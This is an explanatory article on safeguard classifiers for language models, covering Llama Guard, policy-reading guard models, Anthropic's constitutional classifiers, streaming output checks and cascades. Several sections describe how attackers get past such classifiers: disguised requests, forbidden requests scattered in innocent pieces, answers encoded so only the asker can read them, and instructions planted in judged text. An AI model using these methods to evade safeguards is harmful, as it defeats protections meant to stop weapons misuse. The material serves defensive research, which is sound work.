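# Separate safeguard classifiers for the inputs and outputs of language models

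## What a separate safeguard classifier is and why developers use one

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, will try to answer almost anything a user types, and some users ask for things its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. A safeguard classifier is a second model that reads the user's message, the answer, or both, and scores how likely the text is to break a written policy. If the score is too high, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. The developer trains, configures and updates the classifier separately from the model that writes the answers, which is called the target model. Users interact only with the guarded system, which consists of the target model and its classifiers.

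### Refusal training and its gaps

The target model usually has its own defence from refusal training, in which developers reward it for declining forbidden requests and answering permitted ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe this as a yes-or-no decision about the request and show that it can depend heavily on wording. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

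A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give help its policy forbids. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because a model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request on which these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its abilities, so the model can read unusual formats and encodings in which it never learned to refuse requests. Attacks based on these two causes succeeded on over 96% of the forbidden prompts tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 prompts drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (testing in which people play the attacker). Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization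 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two causes.

### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks only the user's message. It can block the message before the target model starts to answer, but it has to predict what the answer would be. An output classifier checks only the answer, so it can catch harmful content however strange the request was, but it may miss an answer that seems harmless without the question. Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the message that prompted it, to address this problem.

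Chat products show an answer while the target model is still writing it, so a classifier that waited for the full answer would delay what the user sees. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which has an output classifier trained to predict at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the prediction passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps the text already shown.

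McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the arrangement down as a rule. Let q be the user's message and m(q) the target's answer to it. The input classifier gives a score f(q) between 0 and 1, the output classifier gives a score g(m(q)) on the same scale, and each has its own threshold:

**The user receives m(q) if f(q) < t_in and g(m(q)) < t_out. Otherwise the user receives a refusal.**

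An exchange classifier fits the same rule with a score that takes both q and m(q).

Suppose the input and output classifiers each block text that scores above 0.5 (the numbers here are invented). A student asks how aspirin relieves pain. The message scores 0.01, the target model's explanation scores 0.02, and the student receives it unchanged. Another user asks outright how to produce a nerve agent. That message scores 0.98, so the input classifier blocks it. The user then disguises the request, which lowers the score to 0.3, and the message reaches the target model. The target model may refuse. If it doesn't, its answer contains fairly plain technical instructions even though the request was disguised. The output classifier scores the answer at 0.9, and the user gets a refusal instead.

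An attacker has to write a single message that gets past the input classifier, makes the target model comply, and produces an answer that the output classifier doesn't flag. The answer also has to be of some use. McKenzie and his co-authors score it against the original, undisguised request, so an attack fails if it gets an answer to a different question. How much harder this is than fooling the target model alone depends on whether a trick that works on one part also works on the others, or at least doesn't make them harder to fool.

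Harmless messages must also pass both checks, so the combined false positive rate (the share of harmless traffic blocked) is at least the higher of the two classifiers' rates and can be as high as their sum.

### Thresholds, success rates and two kinds of attacker

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Because harmful text is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, or 400 in every million. A classifier that caught all 400 with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so about five out of seven of its flags would be wrong.

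For this reason, researchers often fix the false positive rate first and then measure how much harm gets through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Anthropic's first system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. McKenzie and colleagues let their pipelines refuse 15% of harmless queries. They call this rate impractically high for most applications and chose it to favour the defender. An attack that fails against such a strict pipeline might still get through one set for everyday use.

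The attack success rate is the usual measure of how often attacks get past a safeguard. It is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a specified judge scores as harmful. The judge is generally another language model, and its criteria vary between tests. In *STACK*, an answer counts only if the judge gives it the highest harmfulness rating. In Anthropic's tests, the judge marks an answer against a checklist of technical points, and the answer counts if it earns at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's answer. Two success rates are hard to compare unless the judge and the false positive rate are the same in both.

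They also depend on who is attacking. An ordinary misuser types a forbidden request, perhaps tries a trick copied from a forum, and gives up when it fails. A test on a fixed set of prompts is a reasonable guide to how well a classifier will stop such people. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on how the system responded to the last, using refusals to work out what the classifier blocks. Results on a fixed set can badly overstate the protection against this attacker, who looks for attacks that the set left out.

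Anthropic's work is aimed mostly at universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that let a persistent attacker get answers to most forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed help with many separate steps, so one leaked answer would be of little use. The help would also have to be reliable, because he couldn't check it himself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The comparison covers each model's safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from classifiers. It does suggest measuring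 protection against a determined expert in hours of work, because both models were broken and a pass-or-fail test would have missed the difference between them.

### The case for keeping it separate

Developers have mostly practical reasons to use a separate classifier rather than put all their effort into the target model itself, and each reason comes with a drawback.

**A developer can update the classifier without retraining the target model.** Anthropic writes the classifier's policy as a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't permitted, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. When a new threat appears, the developers rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Changing the target model takes more care. McKenzie and colleagues note that major developers are not publicly known to have adopted several promising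 methods for hardening the model itself, and suspect the reasons are lost capability, over-refusal and complicated implementation.

Some classifiers don't need retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) that read the developer's policy each time they run and reason about whether a text breaks it. According to the trade publication TechInformed, OpenAI warns in its technical report that these models can be too slow and need too much computing power to run on all traffic, and that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

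**One classifier can serve many models.** A classifier that reads text works the same way whichever model wrote the text. Cunningham and colleagues considered it reasonable to compare a classifier that guarded Claude Opus 4 with an older pair that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, because they thought the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, a good classifier keeps most of its value when it guards a new model. Activation probes are an exception because they read a model's internal activations instead of its text, and developers have to train them for each model.

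A separate classifier must run on every message, which adds computation and delay. Anthropic's first system increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%, though later designs cut this steeply. To limit the added computation and delay, developers usually make the classifier smaller than the model it monitors. McKenzie and colleagues required this in their experiments because they expect most real deployments to use a smaller classifier.

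The most serious drawback of a small separate classifier seems to be that it may miss things the larger model understands, such as a request written in an obscure encoding. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers will use abilities that the model has and the mechanism lacks. However, disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two disguises of the sort that had beaten earlier classifiers, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get a worse answer from the model. But some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and nobody has shown that 49% is the best an attacker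 can do.

**The threshold and the policy can differ by product or customer.** A school tutor and a tool for crime novelists can use the same target model with different classifier settings. Markov and colleagues cited this kind of control as one reason for building a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for products with teenage users.

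A setting for a whole product still cannot supply the context of a single message. Markov and colleagues point out that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their policy but may be acceptable in a story. A classifier that receives only that line cannot distinguish the two cases. Its mistakes are also unevenly distributed. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The developers added contrasting training examples written from templates, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

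**The target does not have to become more cautious.** A developer who relies on the target alone can increase safety only by making it refuse more often, and it will then refuse more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With a classifier, the target can stay as helpful as it was.

Part of this gain only moves refusals from the target to the classifier, which doesn't help a user whose legitimate question is still refused. Sharma and colleagues found that adding classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A classifier that can only pass or block is also a poor fit for dual-use requests, where the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A general answer to a question about a virus may be harmless while a detailed protocol is not. Yuan and colleagues addressed this problem by training the target model itself. In the method they used for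 GPT-5, the model's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a useful partial answer earns more than a bare refusal. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) likewise calls the choice between complying and refusing insufficient for dual-use prompts. Both works are about how models behave and how to evaluate them, but the objection applies equally to a classifier's blocking threshold. The two methods can be combined, since an output classifier has less to block when the target has learned to stop at the general answer.

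### From comment moderation to Llama Guard

The first tools developers used were built to moderate online discussion. Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, and publishers and platforms use the scores to find abusive posts. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version with about 102 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size they chose so that it could respond quickly. Its training data included billions of messages and comments from online forums. Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service's last day will be 31 December 2026, citing falling demand for a standalone tool.

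Markov and colleagues designed OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier for the inputs and outputs of language models. It was a lightweight GPT model with eight outputs: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and a severe form of each of the first three. Harmful examples were scarce in real traffic, so the developers used the current version of the classifier to select likely or uncertain cases for people to label. This method found up to 22 times more of the rare material than random sampling did.

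OpenAI also compared its classifier with Jigsaw's Perspective, on a measure where 1 is perfect. On violence in OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.74 and Perspective scored 0.52. On toxic comments in Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93, though OpenAI's categories only roughly matched Jigsaw's. Each tool did better on the policy it was built for, which is a problem for developers whose policy differs from both.

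Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, partly to address shortcomings in existing moderation tools. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that each tool enforced a fixed policy, and that developers could not fine-tune the tools for their own use because they were available only through an online service. The tools also did not distinguish between the user and the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is innocent but the answer advises a crime, so a classifier needs to assess the two separately.

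Inan and colleagues' remaining objection was that the older tools were small models of limited ability. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned language model that takes the policy as part of its input. Although its makers picked the smallest version of Llama 2 to save on cost, its 7 billion parameters are nearly seventy times Perspective's 102 million. Because Llama Guard works by following instructions, it may also follow instructions planted in the text it is supposed to judge, a new kind of weakness that Inan and colleagues list among its limitations.

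## Llama Guard and classifiers that read the policy as part of their input

Llama Guard reads a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Because the list is text in the prompt, a developer can, in principle, change the policy by editing the list, without changing the model. Much of the later research on guard models tests how well this works.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

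Inan and colleagues designed a prompt for Llama Guard with four parts: guidelines that number the categories and describe what is and isn't acceptable under each; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation, which may have many turns; and the format for Llama Guard's answer. The same model can check both inputs and outputs with only a change to the prompt's wording. When it checks an output, it also sees the message the assistant was responding to, so in that role it is an exchange classifier.

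Llama Guard's first line of output is "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line listing the categories that the text violates. A threshold needs a number to act on, and the number comes from the way language models produce text. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each one token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so a single probability can serve as the score:

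**score = probability that the first token of the answer is "unsafe", given the guidelines, the instruction, the conversation and the format**

To score a single category, the developer lists only that category in the guidelines and runs the model, so scoring all six of Llama Guard's categories separately takes six runs.

Those six are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers whatever crimes the other five leave out. The guidelines can be quite specific. For example, if a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Inan and colleagues offer the list as a sample and don't claim it is complete. It has no category for privacy or bad medical advice, for instance.

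### Training the model to use the list

Meta built Llama Guard's training data from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. Inan and colleagues kept only the first user message from each and had one of Meta's Llama models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled every message and every answer as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. The developers randomly split the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs three to one between training and testing.

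The categories are very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for self-harm. The published score for self-harm prompts is probably based on about 22 harmful examples, a quarter of the 89. All the fine-tuning data is in English, and Inan and colleagues don't promise adequate performance in other languages.

If every training example came with the same six categories, the model could learn to ignore the list, because "unsafe" would always mean the same thing. Inan and colleagues wanted it to judge only by the categories in front of it. Let L be the set of categories that the prompt lists and V the set that the text violates. The rule they wanted the model to learn is:

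**The correct answer is "unsafe" if L and V have at least one category in common. Otherwise it is "safe".**

Meta's researchers altered Llama Guard's training examples in two ways to teach it to apply only the categories listed in its input. In some examples, they removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with a burglary is therefore unsafe when criminal planning is on the list and safe when it isn't. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise that a particular number meant crime.

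This trains the model to detect whether a category is in its input. It does much less to teach the model to use the category's description, because "Sexual Content" had the same meaning in every example that included it. A model could do well by relying on the titles alone, and it would then apply the wrong rule when a developer keeps a title but rewrites the description.

### Results on familiar policies

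Inan and colleagues report their results as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the curve plots one against the other at every threshold. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set, which is about 0.48 for Llama Guard's prompts.

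| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Much of Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's data comes from the choice of test. The test examples came from the same pool as its training examples, and the same team labelled them under the same policy. The other tools were built for different policies. OpenAI's tool, for example, scored 0.035 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons because it had no category for weapons.

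ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 examples from real chatbot conversations, gives a fairer comparison because none of the three tools had trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest, though much lower than on its own test set. It also nearly matched OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's own data, which Llama Guard had not trained on.

Inan and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a general model with no special training for moderation, on Meta's prompts. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.816 and Llama Guard 0.872. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. The gap is small given that GPT-4 lacked the training and the test was based on Llama Guard's policy. GPT-4 caught more of the unsafe prompts (94.7% against 86.4%) but also flagged more harmless ones.

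### How much of the new policy does the model use?

The main evidence that developers can customise Llama Guard comes from OpenAI's moderation data, a set of 1,680 examples. Llama Guard scored 0.837 when its prompt contained Meta's categories, which were the wrong policy for this data. It scored 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four worked examples for each category. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856.

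Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting the model through its prompt is effective, but the new categories added only 0.010. The two policies largely agree, since both forbid hate, violence, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. If two policies gave the same verdict on 95 of 100 messages, a classifier that ignored the new policy and applied the old one perfectly would still get 95 right. The larger gain from worked examples is also hard to interpret, because examples show the model what the test data look like as well as what the policy means.

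Llama Guard did worse when it was scored by category and had to name the right OpenAI one, partly because Meta's policy combines hate and violence, which OpenAI's policy separates. Including examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in several categories.

Further training is a more dependable way to adapt Llama Guard than editing the policy text, but it is less convenient and requires labelled data. After fine-tuning on 20% of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard performed about as well as plain Llama 2 did after training on all of it.

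Testing whether a classifier follows a new rule requires cases where the old and new policies lead to different verdicts. In this invented example, a recipe site runs a guard model on its cooking assistant's answers, and the policy includes the rule "The assistant must not recommend alcoholic drinks." A user asks what to drink with roast lamb, and the assistant suggests a glass of Rioja. The guard model scores the answer at 0.93, above the 0.5 threshold, so the user gets a refusal.

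The site then decides that this is too strict for adult readers. An editor changes the line to "The assistant may recommend alcoholic drinks with food, unless the user says they are under 18." This doesn't require collecting examples or retraining the model. The next time someone asks about lamb, the guard model receives the new sentence along with the conversation. If it follows the sentence, its score for the Rioja answer might drop to 0.08, and the answer goes through. If the score only drops to 0.85, users still get refusals despite the new policy.

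A careful editor would test a second conversation, in which the user mentions being 16. The recommendation breaks both versions of the policy, so the score should stay high. This check distinguishes a guard model that applies the rule from one that lowers its score whenever the word "may" appears.

### Guard models after Llama Guard

Meta has since released Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, Google has released ShieldGemma, and Alibaba's Qwen team has released Qwen3Guard. *RePolicy* (2026) compares safeguards for AI agents, including the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. It groups all three model families as moderation under predefined categories, and contrasts them with guard models such as DynaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which apply a policy that the user supplies.

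The division is not strict, because a developer can put new rules into the prompt of a guard model that learned fixed categories, though the rules may have little effect. *AdaGuard* (2026) gave Qwen3Guard a custom policy as context, and the model still sorted texts by its own fixed taxonomy. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) added an unsafe category called "Policy Violations" to Llama Guard 3's prompt and explained that breaking any of the listed rules counted as unsafe. The model reached an F1 of only 13.1% on their test.

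That test, DynaBench, differs greatly from ordinary moderation. Its rules come from business settings, and some, such as a limit of three sentences per answer, have nothing to do with safety. Hoover and his co-authors were thinking of cases like Air Canada's chatbot, which mistakenly offered customers refunds that the airline then had to honour. Standard lists of harms don't include refunds. The 543 test conversations come with policies of up to 91 rules, with a median of 10, and the guard model has to determine whether the assistant broke any of them.

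Some of Llama Guard 3's failure may also come from its threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested several guard models on cases about data protection, finance and other regulated fields. The models flagged few violations at their default thresholds. When the researchers reset each threshold using ten labelled pairs of cases, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 0.158 to 0.804, and that of a small version of Llama Guard 3 from 0.265 to 0.580. A developer who changes a guard model's policy should therefore expect to reset its threshold, which takes at least a few labelled examples.

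Hoover and his co-authors trained DynaGuard to read the policy from the start. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies, which they paired with simulated conversations that followed or broke them. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge best that way, and DynaGuard learned to check a conversation against the whole policy at once. Half of its initial training examples came from these conversations and half from existing safety datasets. The larger DynaGuard model, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o-mini on DynaBench.

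OpenAI recommends its policy-reading models, gpt-oss-safeguard, for subtle policies, or where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier and can tolerate some delay. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests whether models given several policies together can label a text correctly under every one. The larger safeguard model did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. Most of this difference was hidden on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, where the policy is familiar and the safeguard model's F1 was 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the general model.

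### Tests with unfamiliar rules

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a harder version of the multi-policy test. They wrote 1,000 conversations and gave each one three policies of increasing difficulty. At the first level, the model can check each rule separately. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn an acceptable answer into a violation. The third rewrites the policy around invented concepts that the model has to learn from the prompt, so it can't rely on what it already knows about harmful content. The model has to name exactly the rules the conversation breaks, usually about six out of a total of 16 to 33 rules.

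| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A single mistake makes a case count as wrong, so these percentages understate how useful a model might be for blocking, which often only requires noticing that some rule was broken. The drop between levels is more informative. gpt-oss-safeguard almost never produced a correct set once the rules depended on each other, but it recovered most of the loss when Zhang and his co-authors gave it one rule at a time, along with the relevant exceptions and conditions. It can apply the rules but fails to work out which of them interact. Splitting up the policy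 takes more computation, because a policy with 29 rules requires 29 runs for each conversation.

The models' errors on separate rules often came from flagging a rule because its vocabulary appeared in the conversation, regardless of who had said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had reported or denied as one the chatbot endorsed.

Removing a rule is a simpler test of whether a model is using it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, so the correct verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% on another test set.

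Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, since the models differ in more than their training, but it shows that a guard model made for custom policies can depend less on the policy than a general model half its size. The deletion test resembles a step in Meta's 2023 training of Llama Guard, which removed the violated categories and relabelled the example. Li and colleagues did not run the test on Llama Guard.

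When a rule is deleted, it can also be unclear whether the guard model should still block the text that the rule covered. A developer may be happy for it to block a dangerous request even if the policy no longer mentions it. But if a new rule expressly permits the text, the model is wrong to block it.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore tested reversed rules, in a design where neither the rule nor the case gives away the answer. In one of their examples, a bank may use simplified checks on a dormant retail account below $1,000 and on a dormant institutional account below $5,000. The alternative rule swaps the two limits. One case describes a retail account holding $2,500, and the other an institutional account holding the same sum. This gives four combinations:

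| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule appears once with each verdict, and so does each case. A classifier that reads only the case must give the same answer both times that case appears, so it always gets two of the four rows right. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16.

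The researchers wrote 200 such sets and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random violation above a random compliant case (0.5 is chance). Llama Guard 3 scored 0.500 and Qwen3Guard 0.515. Those results were inevitable because the researchers never showed these models the rule, so they don't measure how either would respond to a custom category in its prompt. The result for LPG, the guard model that Li and colleagues built to tie each verdict to a specific rule, matters more because LPG did receive the rule. It scored 0.535 and got all four combinations right in 1% of sets.

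In a further experiment, Sadhu and colleagues took 182 cases that LPG had correctly flagged and replaced only the violated rule with its permissive counterpart. LPG changed its verdict in 7.1% of them. In related runs with the violated rule in place, it correctly identified that rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. LPG could therefore find the relevant rule and still reach a verdict that hardly depended on the rule's content. A log that cites a clause for every block could give an auditor false reassurance.

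The bank example requires reading a number and comparing it with a limit, which is harder than most moderation, so a small model might fail at that step rather than ignore the rule. The researchers' control makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. An 8-billion-parameter general model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. With reasoning, it got all four combinations right in 74.4% of a sample of 40 sets. The researchers tried only one prompt, and the sample is small. They also left gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model most likely to benefit from reasoning first, out of the audit.

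The audit also casts doubt on some earlier benchmarks. On DynaBench's test set, a classifier that counted words in the conversation and never saw the policy reached an AUROC of 0.982, so a high score on such a test is not evidence that a guard model follows the policy. LPG scored 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case, and 0.913 with no policy. Sadhu and colleagues think the policy text mostly pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the limited space that LPG reads.

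For harms that nearly every policy forbids, this may not matter much. A guard model that blocks instructions for a nerve agent gives the same protection whether it blocks them because they look dangerous or because of a particular clause. The problem matters more when a developer's rule differs from what the model already treats as harmful. The model may still block legitimate users after the developer permits something new, as with the Rioja, and may still let through misuse that looks harmless after the developer prohibits it.

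### Teaching a model to follow the text

Changing the training data is one possible remedy. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that placing a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to it. Its developers therefore train the model on the same content under different policies and recompute the correct label each time, so a memorised link between content and label gives wrong answers. This goes further than Llama Guard's augmentations because it can change a rule's wording as well as whether the rule is on the list. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same idea to test guard models for images, including Llama Guard 4, by keeping the image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

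Simply adding policies to the training data seems to achieve less. *UniGuard* (2026) reports training a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on policies from PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark about rules for web agents. This raised the model's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 but brought only minor gains on two others, one of them DynaBench.

The evidence for letting the model reason before it answers is stronger. Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B notice deleted rules, and it took the general model in the reversed-rule test from chance to getting most sets fully correct. When Zhang and his co-authors raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, a score that gives credit for nearly complete answers rose by 14.5 points on the invented policies but barely changed on separate rules.

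However, reasoning is slow. In tests by Li and colleagues on a single processor, Qwen3-4B took about a quarter of a second per example when it answered directly and almost ten seconds when it reasoned first. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, examines. In some cases OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner without making the user wait and steps in if it finds something unsafe, though the user may already have read part of the answer by then.

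## Constitutional classifiers, cascades and activation probes

People labelled Llama Guard's training examples, but a language model writes most of the examples for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Retraining such a classifier after a policy change is slower than editing a prompt, but the classifier doesn't have to interpret an unfamiliar rule every time it runs, something many of the guard models in the previous section did badly.

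### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's "constitution" has a harmful part and a harmless part. In the version for chemical weapons that Sharma and colleagues published, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The harmless part is much longer and lists school chemistry, cooking, water purification and topics unrelated to chemistry. It also lists crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content and other safeguards have to handle those crimes.

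A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes user requests for each topic, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removes accidental refusals, because a refusal labeled harmful would teach the classifier to flag refusals. The developers also add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

The developers then augment the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once, while keeping the labels the same. The training data therefore contains the same forbidden request in many forms. Classifiers were generally more robust when they were larger or were trained with more data or more kinds of transformation.

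Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks, which improved their first classifiers. They left these examples out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the line between harmless and harmful less clear.

Training on examples from the harmless half of the constitution helped the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Including these examples raised robustness by over 40%, even though the training data contained ordinary conversations either way. The likely reason is that developers set the classifier's threshold by looking at harmless traffic. If the classifier gives chemistry homework a high score, they have to raise the threshold to let the homework through, which also lets more weapons questions through.

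The finished classifiers still had trouble with advanced science. They wrongly flagged 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, which is written for people with graduate training, compared with 1.5% of those from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small models can't handle advanced chemistry.

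Anthropic also got better results by starting from a language model that had no safety training. A model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has to unlearn this before it can apply a narrower rule. Some of the guard models in the previous section may have kept applying their old categories for a similar reason.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

The January 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier computed its score from the probability of its next word, much as Llama Guard does. It also learned to flag any attempt to teach the target model a secret code, whatever the code was for, because the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

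The output classifier needs a score at every token, so Anthropic added a small component called a value head, which computes the score from the classifier's internal state. Having the classifier give its verdict by predicting the next word was more accurate in tests, but the value head was simpler to run while an answer was streaming.

In training, the classifier reads an answer one token at a time and tries to predict the label of the whole answer. The penalty at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The total is:

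**loss = λ × (penalty for predicting the text badly) + the sum, over all tokens, of the penalty for predicting the final label from the text so far**

The first term keeps the model good at ordinary language, and λ sets how much it counts.

A stopped answer stays stopped. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues wanted the prediction at each token to be the highest probability that the classifier had given so far. A harmless sentence late in the answer then can't cancel an earlier alarm. But only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal under this rule, which made training unstable. They therefore began with the ordinary probability at each token, s, and shifted gradually towards the running maximum:

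**prediction at token t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)**

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Stopping an answer is useful only if it happens before the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues checked this by cutting each blocked answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. Of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 (1.17%) were still harmful after the cut.

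### Why the classifier needs both sides

Further testing revealed two weaknesses that come from judging inputs and outputs separately. An attacker can scatter a forbidden request in innocent-looking pieces through a longer text and leave the target model to reassemble it. An attacker can also have the target model disguise its answer so that only someone who has read the request can understand it.

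In the January 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the user's message, then the answer in batches of tokens as the target model writes it, using the message as context. It stores its earlier computations so it doesn't reread the message for each batch.

The existing input classifier worked well without special training when the researchers let it continue from the prompt into the answer. They had expected this to help with requests split into scattered pieces, because the pieces often come together once the target model starts to respond, and the result tends to resemble the codes that the classifier could already catch.

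Although the attacker now faced one classifier instead of two, red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. The text available to a classifier seems to matter more than the number of classifiers. However, the safeguards used 50% more compute, because a classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku now processed the answers instead of a smaller model.

### Cascades

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes the decision.

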